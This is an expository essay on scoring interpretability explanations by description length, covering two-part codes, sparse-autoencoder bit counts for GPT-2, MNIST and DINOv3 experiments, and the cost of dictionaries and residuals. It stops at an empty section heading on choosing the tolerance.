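# Measuring the quality of an explanation by the bits it saves and the bits it costs

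## What it means for an explanation to save more bits than it costs

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and the people who ran the training may have little idea how the finished network does its job. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how networks work. Its explanations include catalogues of the concepts a network represents at some layer, accounts of the steps by which it adds two numbers, and short descriptions of when one of its internal units becomes active.

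Explanations of this sort are easy to produce but hard to grade. Information theory offers one way to grade them. Suppose a sender has to describe the network's behaviour to a receiver, exactly or to within some agreed error. The *baseline* is the number of bits this takes with no explanation. The *explanation cost* is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the *remaining cost* is the number needed to describe the behaviour once the receiver has the explanation. The *net saving* is the baseline minus both costs. It is positive only when the explanation saves more bits than it costs.

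### Bits and code lengths

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so an event of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits and an event that is certain carries none.

The formula gets its practical meaning from codes, which give each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. There are only two strings of length one, four of length two, and so on, so giving some messages short strings means giving others long ones. Probabilities are limited in the same way, because they have to sum to one. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats the correspondence between code lengths and probabilities as the most important observation in the subject. Every probability distribution has a code whose lengths are log2(1/p), rounded up to whole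 bits, and every code that a receiver can decode without separators corresponds to a distribution. When the sender codes a long message as a whole, the rounding adds at most one bit, so Grünwald ignores it and lets code lengths be fractions.

The *entropy* of a source is its average code length under the best possible code. It equals the sum of p log2(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. If a tenth of answers are yes and the rest are no, a yes takes 3.32 bits and a no takes 0.15, for an average of 0.47 bits per answer. A code built for the wrong distribution takes more bits on average. For example, a code that treats yes and no as equally likely uses one bit per answer, more than twice as many as necessary.

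### The two-part code and the MDL principle

The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to transmit it under an agreed code, and any regularity in it can reduce that number. Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program reproduces it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Whatever code the sender and receiver fixed beforehand, at most a fraction 2^−k of sequences can be shortened by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The third has exactly four 0s for every 1 and no other visible pattern. Fewer than 2^7,213 sequences fit that description, so the sender can state the proportion and then use at most 7,213 bits to give the sequence's position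 in an ordered list of the candidates.

A message of that last form is a *two-part code*. The sender uses L(H) bits to state a hypothesis H, then L(D|H) bits to state the data D with the help of H. When H assigns probabilities to data, L(D|H) is log2(1/P(D|H)). The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle is to prefer the hypothesis that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). Curve fitting shows why both terms matter. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point in a small data set and leaves no errors to send, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits to describe but may leave large errors. A curve between these extremes tends to give the smallest total, and it usually predicts new points better than either.

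The minimum description length (MDL) principle goes back to Jorma Rissanen. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) proposed choosing a model of a time series by the number of digits it takes to write down the observed series. This criterion determines both how many parameters to use and what values they should have. Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, ten years earlier. In the 1960s, Solomonoff and Kolmogorov also worked on an idealised version, in which the description length of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a constant, but for a small data set the constant may be larger than the data, and no program can compute the length in general. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted codes whose lengths can be calculated.

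### A thousand yes-or-no observations

Suppose we have 1,000 yes-or-no observations, of which 100 are yes. They could record, for example, whether a unit in a network was active on each of 1,000 inputs. Sending them uncompressed takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits in total.

The sender could begin by stating the rate of yes answers. It is worth giving a rate estimated from n observations only to a precision of about 1/√n, which for n = 1,000 means roughly 32 distinguishable values, or about 5 bits (half of log2 n). Given a rate of one in ten, the 100 yes answers cost 332 bits and the 900 no answers cost 137, or 469 together. The total is 474. (Rounding the rate to the nearest of the 32 values can add a bit or two, which the figures here leave out.)

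Or the sender could list the positions of the yes answers, in effect a lookup table. There are about 2^464 ways to choose 100 positions out of 1,000, so identifying the right one takes about 464 bits. The receiver also needs the count of yes answers, which takes another 10 bits because it can be any number from 0 to 1,000. Nothing else needs to be sent, so the total is again 474 bits. The lookup table reproduces every observation without error but saves nothing over stating only the rate (on unrounded figures it is 0.4 bits worse).

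Now suppose the yes answers fall on every tenth item, and the sender can state this rule in 20 bits. After stating the rule, the sender again has nothing left to send.

| Description | Explanation cost | Remaining cost | Total | Saving against raw | Saving against the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −526 |
| Rate of yes answers | 5 | 469 | 474 | 526 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 474 | 0 | 474 | 526 | about 0 |
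| "Every tenth item" | 20 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 454 |

So the rule has a net saving of 980 bits against the raw digits, or 454 bits against the rate. Both figures are correct, but each is meaningful only with its baseline. The difference of 526 bits comes from knowing that yes is rare, which anyone could learn by counting. Changing the baseline can even turn a net saving into a net loss. An explanation that costs 500 bits and leaves nothing to send saves 500 bits against the raw digits but loses 26 against the rate.

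Few explanations of real networks will fit as neatly as this one. If five of the yes answers had been at positions outside the pattern, ten items would disagree with the rule. The sender would have to list them, using 78 bits for their positions and 10 for how many there are, which would raise the total to 108 bits. That is still 366 bits better than the rate, so a rule with exceptions can be a very good explanation as long as the total includes the bits needed to list the exceptions.

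The amount of data matters too. With only 30 observations and three yes answers, the rate or the lookup table would have taken about 17 bits, fewer than the 20-bit rule. With 40 observations, the rule would have saved a bit or two. The rule is equally true in both cases. Grünwald makes the general point in his tutorial when he defends MDL against the complaint that the world is complicated. He argues that choosing simple hypotheses while data are scarce is a strategy, not a claim that they are more likely to be true.

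### Agreeing on the code beforehand

The 20 bits for the rule were an assumption, but they can be roughly accounted for. A simple code for whole numbers in Grünwald's tutorial uses 2 log2 k + 1 bits for the number k, so the period of ten takes just under 8 bits. The starting position, one of ten, takes another 3.3. That leaves about 9 bits to pick out the form "every k-th item" from a list of some 500 forms that a rule could take. If the sender and receiver shared a list of a million forms, the same rule would take 31 bits. The extra 11 bits make no difference here because they are few compared with 454. But if two rival explanations were only 10 bits apart, the length of the list could determine which one came out ahead.

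Worse, a sender who chooses the code after seeing the data can make anything look compressible. The sender could assign the observed sequence the codeword 1 and "explain" all 1,000 observations in one bit. For this reason, Grünwald insists that the guarantee against lucky compression covers only codes fixed before anyone sees the data. In MDL as he presents it, the code length of the data given a hypothesis has only one reasonable definition, but the code length of the hypothesis has many. He calls a two-part score "crude" when the scorer has just picked a code that seemed sensible. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes how much freedom there is in specifying a two-part code. It also proves that there are universal two-part codes, which do as well as any other two-part code on every data set, up to an additive constant. This guarantee is useful when the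 data set is enormous, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the rivals 10 bits apart.

What Grünwald calls refined MDL often avoids the arbitrary choice of a code for each hypothesis by assigning one penalty, in bits, to a whole family of hypotheses, based on how well the family can fit data of every possible kind. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, show that the penalty for a family with one unknown yes-or-no rate is within a constant of half of log2 n, which is where the 5 bits above came from. The penalty can differ even between families with the same number of parameters. In a psychophysics example that Grünwald reports, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated small samples from Fechner's law, which relates the strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength using two parameters. Stevens' law, a rival that also has two parameters, fitted the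 samples better than Fechner's in 67% of trials. Stevens' law is more flexible, so it fits noise more easily and should receive a larger penalty.

A *prequential* code transmits the data without stating a hypothesis. The receiver predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and the sender uses more bits for observations the prediction made less likely. In the example, the receiver can estimate the chance of a yes after m observations by adding one half to the number of yes answers so far and dividing by m + 1. The first answer then takes one bit, later ones generally take fewer as the estimate settles, and the total is again about 474 bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prefer this code for neural networks in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, arguing that two-part codes are generally suboptimal and that writing down millions of weights requires an awkward choice of precision.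 They measure a network's complexity by subtracting the code length of the labels under the trained network from the prequential code length. On two standard sets of labelled images, this measure's correlation with the network's generalization error exceeded 0.9.

That is a good result for measuring a network's complexity, but a prequential code never writes the model down, so it leaves nothing to read for someone who wants to understand the network. An explanation has to be stated before anyone can use it, which is probably a good reason to keep the two-part form in interpretability despite its inefficiency.

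### What there is to score in a network

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally on a given input. The small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 of them at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Individual activations seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature is active on some inputs and ideally stands for one concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activations. One publicly available SAE for GPT-2 has a dictionary of 25,000 features, and an average of 65 are active on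 each token. This average is called the *L0*. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations is the *residual*, and the amount of error allowed in scoring is the *tolerance*.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that this is very close to a two-part code. The sender transmits the list of active features and the decoder, and the receiver rebuilds the activations to within the tolerance. Zemel and Hinton (1993) applied the idea to neural networks much earlier, in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, where they trained autoencoders to find internal representations that can be described in few bits and still allow accurate reconstruction of the input.

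The same method applies to other objects. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one particular computation, and surprise accounting scores an explanation of its behaviour by adding how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the behaviour remains given that explanation. The method fits less well for a proof that a network achieves at least some level of performance, because the shortfall is the gap between the proven and actual performance, and there is no natural way to convert that gap into bits.

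| Object | What the scorer charges for | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The features active on each input, their strengths, and the dictionary | The residual, free of charge up to the tolerance |
| A circuit's behaviour | The facts stated about the circuit | The surprise of the behaviour, given those facts |
| A performance bound | The length of the proof | The gap between the proven and the actual performance |
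| Weights | The parts of the weights in use on each input | The mismatch between the network and what those parts reproduce |
| A label in words | The words | The activity of the feature that a reader of the label cannot predict |

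## Scoring a dictionary of features

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations (reconstruction error) and how few features they use to do it (L0). They treat a low L0 as a sign that the features are interpretable, because checking interpretability directly is slow. A person or another language model has to look at what each feature responds to and judge whether it makes sense. In October 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues argued that L0 is a poor guide at the extreme and proposed choosing between SAEs by description length instead.

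### Why sparsity alone rewards memorising

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct a set of activations equally well, one with 65 active features per token and the other with 40. The SAE with 40 is better by the usual comparison, no matter how large its dictionary is. But a larger dictionary makes it easier to reach a low L0, the average number of active features per token, because it can have a single feature for something a small dictionary has to build from several. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation in the data set, which gives an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction.

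This dictionary is a lookup table. Reading its entries would teach us nothing about what different activations have in common, and it can only approximate a new activation with the nearest stored one. Yet neither L0 nor the reconstruction error penalizes it for this.

L0 omits the bits needed to identify the active features. Picking one entry out of D takes log2 D bits, so doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active feature. A larger dictionary reduces the number of features to send but increases the bits needed for each one, so the total may be smallest at an intermediate dictionary size.

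### From a tolerance to a total

The scorer first sets a tolerance. It can be a limit on the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations, or on how much worse the language model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. For small data sets, Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the squared error on held-out data, which makes it harder for an SAE to meet the tolerance by memorising.

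The scorer then trains a range of SAEs that meet the error tolerance, with different dictionary sizes and L0 values. For each SAE, the scorer rounds the strengths of the active features more and more coarsely, stopping before the error exceeds the tolerance, to avoid using bits on unnecessary precision.

The rounded strengths give each feature a distribution, and the scorer computes its entropy. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a hundred and, when active, is equally likely to take any of 32 rounded strengths. Telling the receiver whether the feature is active takes 0.081 bits per token on average. Sending the strength takes 5 bits on one token in a hundred, which adds 0.05 bits per token, for a total of 0.131. The scorer adds up these totals over the whole dictionary and chooses the SAE with the smallest sum. The receiver also needs the decoder, but only once, so Ayonrinde and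 colleagues leave it out, assuming the data set is large enough that the decoder would add a negligible number of bits per token.

A reader of the forum version of the paper asked whether some features should have a coarser precision than others, since for some it may matter only whether they are on or off. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that the entropy already adapts to some extent, because a feature with only two values takes at most one bit per token. But they used the same precision for every feature, so a feature whose strength varies a lot without affecting anything still takes as many bits as one whose exact strength matters.

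The same reader asked whether one SAE could need fewer bits than another under a loose tolerance but more under a strict one. The authors expected this to happen when all features share one precision, though they had not tested it rigorously. If they are right, which SAE scores better can depend on the tolerance, so the tolerance shouldn't be chosen arbitrarily.

One way to choose how much error to allow is to ask how much a task can tolerate. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rounding the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and using the results for three tasks. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions hardly fell until the rounding had destroyed about 20% of the variance in the activations. Estimating depth needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy, so a scorer interested in depth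 should accept only about half as much error.

### The price of one token in GPT-2

A simpler formula gives an upper bound without any distributions. For each active feature, the sender uses log2 D bits to name the entry and B bits to give its strength. With L0 features active on average, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to the public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. They take B to be 7, for an 8-bit number without its sign, since the strengths are never negative. Naming one of 25,000 features takes 14.6 bits, so each active feature costs 21.6 bits and a token costs 1,405. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. (Raw activations can be negative, so 8 bits each, or 6,144 in total, would be more accurate.)

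Of the 1,405 bits, 950 encode the features' names and 455 encode their strengths. The names can be sent in fewer bits because the decoder adds the features up, so their order makes no difference. There are about 2^302 ways to order 65 features, so identifying only the set saves about 302 bits. The sender then needs about 647 bits to pick one of the roughly 2^647 possible sets of 65 features out of 25,000, and the total falls to about 1,102 bits.

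If all the features are active equally often, adding up their separate entropies gives 652 bits to identify the active ones. This is slightly more than 647 because the code also allows the number of active features to vary from token to token. Real features differ in how often they are active, which should reduce the total. For example, if 1,000 common features accounted for half of the activity and the other 24,000 for the rest, the total would drop from 652 bits to 563.

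The formula also shows how far a larger dictionary must reduce L0 to lower the total. Doubling this one to 50,000 features would add a bit to each name, so it would lower the total if L0 fell below about 62, which is not a demanding condition. If a larger dictionary cut L0 in half, it could have 80 billion entries before the total got back to 1,405 bits. Names lengthen so slowly as a dictionary grows that they do little to limit its size, as long as the total excludes the bits needed to describe the entries themselves.

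### Correcting the figure for the lookup table

Ayonrinde and colleagues report that the lookup table, which has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, needs 13,993 bits per token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of entries, D, is 50,257^128 and log2 D is 1,999. But only one feature is active, so their own formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits.

A reader of the forum version could not reproduce the printed figure either. Ayonrinde and colleagues explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them, as the formula requires. They also noted that one could leave out the strength, and that 1,999 bits is still more than 1,405.

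| Description of one token's activations | Identifying features | Strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table, as printed | – | – | 13,993 |
| Lookup table, by the formula | 1,999 | 7 | 2,006 |
| SAE, features sent as a list | 950 | 455 | 1,405 |
| SAE, features sent as a set | 647 | 455 | 1,102 |

The SAE still ranks first, but the lookup table needs 1.4 times as many bits as the SAE's 1,405, rather than ten times as many. The lookup table also moves ahead of the raw activations, which rank above it on the printed figures.

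Even this smaller margin depends on giving the lookup table an entry for every possible text. A data set of a billion tokens has at most a billion different activations. Identifying one of them takes 30 bits, or 37 with the strength, so the lookup table easily gets the better score. The formula doesn't count the bits needed to store the dictionary, so it can't rule out memorising on its own. Testing on held-out data helps, because a stored activation is seldom close enough to a new one. But Ayonrinde and colleagues concede in a footnote that they can't always exclude such solutions, since the result depends on the tolerance and the data set.

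The comparison with raw activations has a different problem, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the 5,376 bits reproduce all of it, apart from rounding. The paper calls the comparison "slightly unfair", but a rough calculation suggests that most of the saving comes from the SAE's lower accuracy. If the squared error may average a fraction f of the variance, an ideal code needs half of log2(1/f) bits to send a normally distributed number. Fel and colleagues use the same formula. When f is 0.07, it gives 1.92 bits per number, or 1,473 bits for all 768. The true figure would be lower if some activations vary more than others or if they are correlated.

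If the raw activations are allowed the same error as the SAE's reconstruction, the baseline drops from 5,376 bits to at most 1,473. The SAE's 1,102-bit description may still be shorter, but we can't tell from these figures.

### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, so the experimenter can set the average L0. They chose SAEs that all had a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images, and typically trained them for more than 1,000 passes through the data. They then rounded each active feature's strength to about 5 bits. This changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between SAEs.

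When the dictionary was small and L0 was high, the strengths made up most of the description length, which grew in proportion to L0. The features were small pieces of digits that could belong to many numerals, or diffuse patterns across the whole image. When the dictionary was very large and L0 was low, the bits needed to identify the active features raised the total again, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the data. The description length was lowest between these extremes, where the features resembled pen strokes that could each appear in several digits.

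This result is encouraging because strokes are probably what a person would choose as the parts of a digit, and ranking the same SAEs by L0 would have favoured the copied digits. But it is weak evidence for scoring SAEs on language models. The authors judged the features by looking at a random sample, and the paper reports no ratings by other people. Good features were also easy to recognise because everyone knows how people write digits, whereas the right parts of GPT-2's activations aren't known in advance. The paper applies the formula to only one GPT-2 SAE, so its results can't show where the minimum would be for a language model, or whether the features there would be easier to understand.

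Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the description length started to rise at about the dictionary size where dead features, which are never active, became more common. They did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds for other data, counting dead features would be an easy way to tell that a dictionary is getting too large.

Ramirez and Sapiro had already used MDL to choose dictionaries for sparse coding in 2012. In a closer forerunner, researchers at Anthropic discussed defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations in 2023. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, they found a "bounce" in entropy on synthetic data when the dictionary size matched the correct number of features. The MNIST results show a similar bounce in description length, but MNIST, unlike synthetic data, has no known number of features to compare the minimum with.

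### Features that a reader can take one at a time

Choosing the shortest description alone would not produce good explanations. A powerful nonlinear decoder could probably rebuild the activations from a shorter message than an SAE needs, but the message would be as unreadable as a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call *independent additivity*. The explanation of several features together should be approximately the sum of the explanations of each feature alone.

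The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. For words, it can be as simple as putting adjectives next to each other, as in "big blue bouncy ball". For activations, it is vector addition. An SAE's decoder is additive in this sense because each active feature adds its own direction, scaled by its strength, regardless of which other features are active.

The argument for requiring features to be additive is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs, and no one could study them all, let alone the larger combinations. If the features are additive, a researcher can learn what one represents from the inputs that activate it most strongly, without controlling for the others. The researcher can also strengthen or remove a single feature and interpret the effect on its own.

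The requirement rules out nonlinear decoders in general, since they may make the effect of one feature depend on all the others. It still allows some designs beyond the plain SAE. For instance, it allows features that are active only when a parent feature is active, because a reader could still study each family of features separately.

Independent additivity also affects the score, because the scorer adds the features' entropies as if the features were independent. Suppose two features are each active on one token in a hundred, and always on the same tokens. Their separate entropies total 0.162 bits per token, but a sender who used the fact that they are always active together would need only half as many bits to say when they are active. The scorer accepts this inefficiency so that each feature has its own description length and meaning.

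An additive decoder is not enough to make features understandable. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that sending GPT-2's raw activations satisfies independent additivity, which is true in the sense that a vector is the sum of its coordinates. Yet elsewhere in the paper they describe the same activations as too entangled to interpret. Additivity is easy to check, and any linear decoder satisfies it. But neither additivity nor the bit count measures whether a person can understand each term in the sum.

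### When the shortest code mixes concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this gap in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They also describe a sender and a receiver who share a decoder, but they measure message length by L0, not in bits. They focus on *polysemantic* features, which mix several unrelated concepts. In their toy model, activations are sums of known concept directions, so they can measure how far each learned feature is from the nearest single concept.

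Requiring unmixed features can never lower the best L0 for a given error, because it only removes candidates. The same would be true of a score in bits. When concepts often occur together and the SAE can use only a few features, the requirement can increase error by preventing the SAE from combining concepts in one feature. In one example, Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with three features, two of which could be active at once, on data with four concepts. The features started out almost unmixed, but training rotated them into mixtures because that lowered the error.

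*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues informally that dictionaries should favour separate concepts. In a very small vocabulary, a single word "sidewalktree" might be an efficient way to describe a tree beside a sidewalk. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", that description would need only one word. As in the toy model, the better choice depends on how often the concepts occur apart. If two concepts almost always occur together, merging them can shorten the code, even if a reader would think of them as different things.

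Mencattini and colleagues also tested the automatic measures that researchers use as proxies for interpretability. Their theory implies that a valid measure should get worse predictably as the limits on error and L0 tighten. They checked this on SAEs for GPT-2 and for Gemma, Google's family of open models. No widely used measure clearly passed. Measures that rely on a language model to interpret the features did worse than much simpler ones.

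One missing experiment is to score many language-model SAEs in bits and check whether the ones with short descriptions are also the most interpretable. This is hard to do well because the check would only be as good as the measure of interpretability, which for now would probably have to be human ratings.

### Features with more than one dimension

In a much larger comparison than the one on MNIST, Fel and colleagues, including Pearce and Sharkey, used description length to test whether a feature should be a single direction. Some concepts vary in more than strength. For example, a curve in an image also has an orientation, and an ordinary SAE uses a separate feature for each range of angles. Their alternative is a dictionary of blocks, each containing several directions. When a block is active, the sender gives a position inside it.

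Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify what is active. Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 blocks of three directions each, and 16 blocks are active. Identifying them takes 148 bits. An ordinary SAE with the same 12,288 directions, of which 48 are active, would need 449 bits. But the sender has to give all three coordinates of every active block, including any that make little difference. Larger blocks therefore save bits on identifying what is active but use more on coordinates. The full score also includes the bits needed for the residual and the dictionary.

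Researchers trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3 activations, covering three block designs and a range of sizes. Reconstruction error fell whenever they added blocks, made the blocks larger or allowed more of them to be active, so it could not be used to choose the best block size. Description length could, because it had a minimum. With a tolerance of 20% of the variance, the design whose directions are perpendicular within each block gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. These descriptions were shorter than those using single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested.

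The result was less clear for a design with a less constrained decoder. Its best block size ranged from one to three, so in some settings no larger block beat single directions. The minima were also shallow, and Fel and colleagues trusted the general direction of the effect rather than any particular block size.

They had some independent evidence that blocks are useful as well as short. For each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they looked for the single feature or block that best detected it. Blocks of three directions did better than single directions at every level of sparsity tested. This is a stronger test than looking at a sample of features, but it measures how well a block matches a known category, which is only part of what makes a feature understandable. Since DINOv3 works on images, the question about language models remains open.

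### Putting the bits into training

Training many SAEs to keep one takes a lot of compute. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training objective, so that a single run could optimize directly for a short description. This is hard because the entropy depends on rounded values, while training makes small adjustments to continuous ones.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, do something close to this. Their features are only on or off, which makes the entropy easy to calculate, and they use a smooth approximation of the jump from off to on during training. The training objective penalises reconstruction error, the entropy of each feature over a batch of inputs, and features that vary together. The last penalty matters because the separate entropies add up to the right total only if the features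 are independent.

Cho and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic vectors built from a known number of random yes-or-no choices, which gave them the correct entropy in advance. The autoencoder's estimates were accurate with the entropy and covariance penalties and too high without them. They report that, on activations from language models, the method avoids features that are active on many unrelated inputs and finds more interpretable features than the SAEs they compared it with. But they used a language model to judge interpretability, and the results of Mencattini and colleagues give some reason for caution about such judgements.

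Their objective also differs from a description length at a fixed tolerance, because the experimenter sets the weight of the entropy against the reconstruction error by hand, with a default of 10^−7. Changing this weight changes how much error the method accepts to save a bit. The paper presents the method as a form of *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information about the input passes through the features, and does not claim to minimize a two-part code.

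*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective that can be interpreted more directly in terms of MDL, and applies it to compressing the visual representations in models that handle images and text. One term measures the residual, and another adds up the strengths of the active features. A third adds up the greatest strength that each dictionary entry reaches on any input. The paper interprets these terms as code lengths, though they are sums of magnitudes, not counts of bits. An entry that is useful for one input adds as much to the third term as an entry that reaches the same peak strength and is useful for thousands, so a dictionary of memorised examples makes this term large.

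## Charging for reconstruction error and for the dictionary itself

The 1,405 bits per token for the GPT-2 SAE cover only which features are active and how strongly. The receiver also needs the dictionary to turn this information into activations, and even then the reconstruction is only approximate. A full account would add the bits needed to send the dictionary, and either include the bits needed to send the reconstruction error or give a reason for ignoring it.

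For images, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, added up the code lengths for the error, the strengths and the dictionary, and used the total to choose the number of dictionary entries. They also checked that the total was smaller than a raw description of the data. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) treats passing this check as a condition for a model to be useful.

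### Spreading the dictionary over the tokens

Each entry in the GPT-2 dictionary is a list of 768 numbers, so 25,000 entries contain 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits each, they take about 154 million bits. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so the number of bits per token depends on how many tokens share it. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained these SAEs on 300 million tokens. Over that many tokens, the dictionary takes about half a bit per token, so Ayonrinde and colleagues were right that it hardly matters for a large data set. But over 100,000 tokens, the same dictionary would take 1,536 bits per token, more than the features themselves.

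The choice of 8 bits makes little difference to this. A common rule is to use half of log2 N bits for each number estimated from N observations, which is also where the 5 bits for the rate of yes answers came from in the earlier example. For 300 million tokens, the rule gives 14 bits per number, and the dictionary takes 0.9 bits per token. For 100,000 tokens, it gives 8.3 bits per number, and the dictionary takes about 1,590 bits per token.

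At 8 bits per number, a single dictionary entry takes 6,144 bits, so it has to save at least that much over all the tokens on which it is active. An entry that is active on one token in 100,000 is active on 3,000 tokens in Bloom's training data, so it needs to save only about 2 bits on each. In a data set of 100,000 tokens, it would be active on one token and would have to save all 6,144 bits there. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* proves a similar result for an objective that penalizes each entry's maximum strength. Dropping an entry improves that objective if the entry helps little with reconstruction and its maximum strength is large compared with its total strength over the data, as it is for an entry used only once or twice.

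Counting the dictionary also solves the lookup table problem. A table with one entry for every token in the data needs 6,144 bits per token for its entries, the same as the raw activations at 8 bits per value. The sender needs further bits to say which entry to use, so the table always takes more bits than the raw activations. The earlier formula would also allow a dictionary of 80 billion entries if it halved the L0, but over 300 million tokens that dictionary would add about 1.6 million bits per token.

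Some researchers train SAEs on small data sets. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports its main results for dictionaries of 4,096 entries with 512 numbers each, trained on 200,000 tokens of activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. At 8 bits per number, a standard dictionary of this size adds 84 bits per token. Encoding the names and strengths of 64 active features takes about 919 bits per token, so the dictionary raises the total by 9%, which is enough to change the order of two SAEs with similar scores.

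The dictionary would take 3,355 bits per token if spread over the 5,000 held-out tokens in the same experiment. So the scorer also has to decide which tokens to count. A sender could make the dictionary appear to add almost no bits per token by promising to use it on a trillion future tokens. The number of training tokens is probably the best choice, since the dictionary could have memorised those tokens.

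### What the missing 7% is worth

The baseline for the raw activations was 1,473 bits per token when they were allowed the same 7% error as the SAE's reconstruction. This is also the number of bits saved when the sender has to transmit the residual too. If every activation must arrive with a small average squared error D, a normally distributed number with variance σ² takes at least ½ log2(σ²/D) bits, because the receiver has to distinguish roughly σ/√D values.

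Now make two simplifying assumptions: the activations and the residual are both normally distributed, and each has the same variance in every direction. Without the SAE, each of the 768 numbers takes ½ log2(σ²/D) bits. With it, the sender only has to transmit the residual, whose variance is 0.07σ², so each number takes ½ log2(0.07σ²/D). The error D cancels when we subtract:

768 × ½ log2(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits saved per token.

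The features take 1,405 bits per token, so the net saving is 68 bits per token before counting the dictionary. The dictionary barely changes this when spread over 300 million tokens, but over 100,000 tokens it turns the saving into a loss of more than 1,460 bits per token. The break-even point is about 2.2 million tokens, or about 410,000 if the sender uses the 1,102-bit code, which leaves out the order of the features.

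This calculation is only an illustration, and the 68-bit margin is small enough for rounding to matter. Bloom's SAE for this layer has 24,576 features, of which an average of 65.47 are active, and it explains 92.57% of the variance. Using these figures instead of the rounded ones reduces the net saving from 68 bits to 27.

Real activations depart from the assumptions in ways that matter much more. They vary more in some directions than in others, and a code without an SAE can use this to save bits. Suppose a tenth of the directions carry nine tenths of the variance. At the same 7% error, the best code for normally distributed activations then uses about 3.5 bits for each strong direction and a third of a bit for each weak one, or about 500 bits per token in total. The SAE's code takes more than twice as many, so it would have a large net loss against this baseline. (Telling the receiver which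 directions are strong adds a negligible number of bits per token over 300 million tokens.) A scorer would have to measure the variance of GPT-2's activations in each direction to find out how close they are to this case.

Activations aren't Gaussian either. Among all distributions with the same variances and correlations, the Gaussian takes the most bits to send within a given squared error, so a better code could lower the baseline further. Ramírez and Sapiro point out that Gaussian models fit the statistics of image data poorly, and that earlier denoising methods based on them performed badly. An SAE can be thought of as a non-Gaussian model of activations. Sending the raw numbers is an especially weak baseline, and a fair test would compare the SAE with other good codes.

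Leaving out the residual can also hide large differences between SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several methods on GPT-2 at the same L0, about 32 active features per token. The share of variance explained ranges from 87% for a standard SAE to 98% for one that picks its features by matching pursuit, which chooses them one at a time. By the formula above, the standard SAE saves 1,130 bits per token on the residual, and the matching pursuit SAE saves 2,167.

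The size of the residual also varies between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on activations from many models. With 32 features active, the residual was 0.39 for DINOv2-base, an image model, and 0.19 for bge-base, a text model. A comparison that left out the residual would therefore overstate the quality of the image dictionary more.

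### Choosing the tolerance

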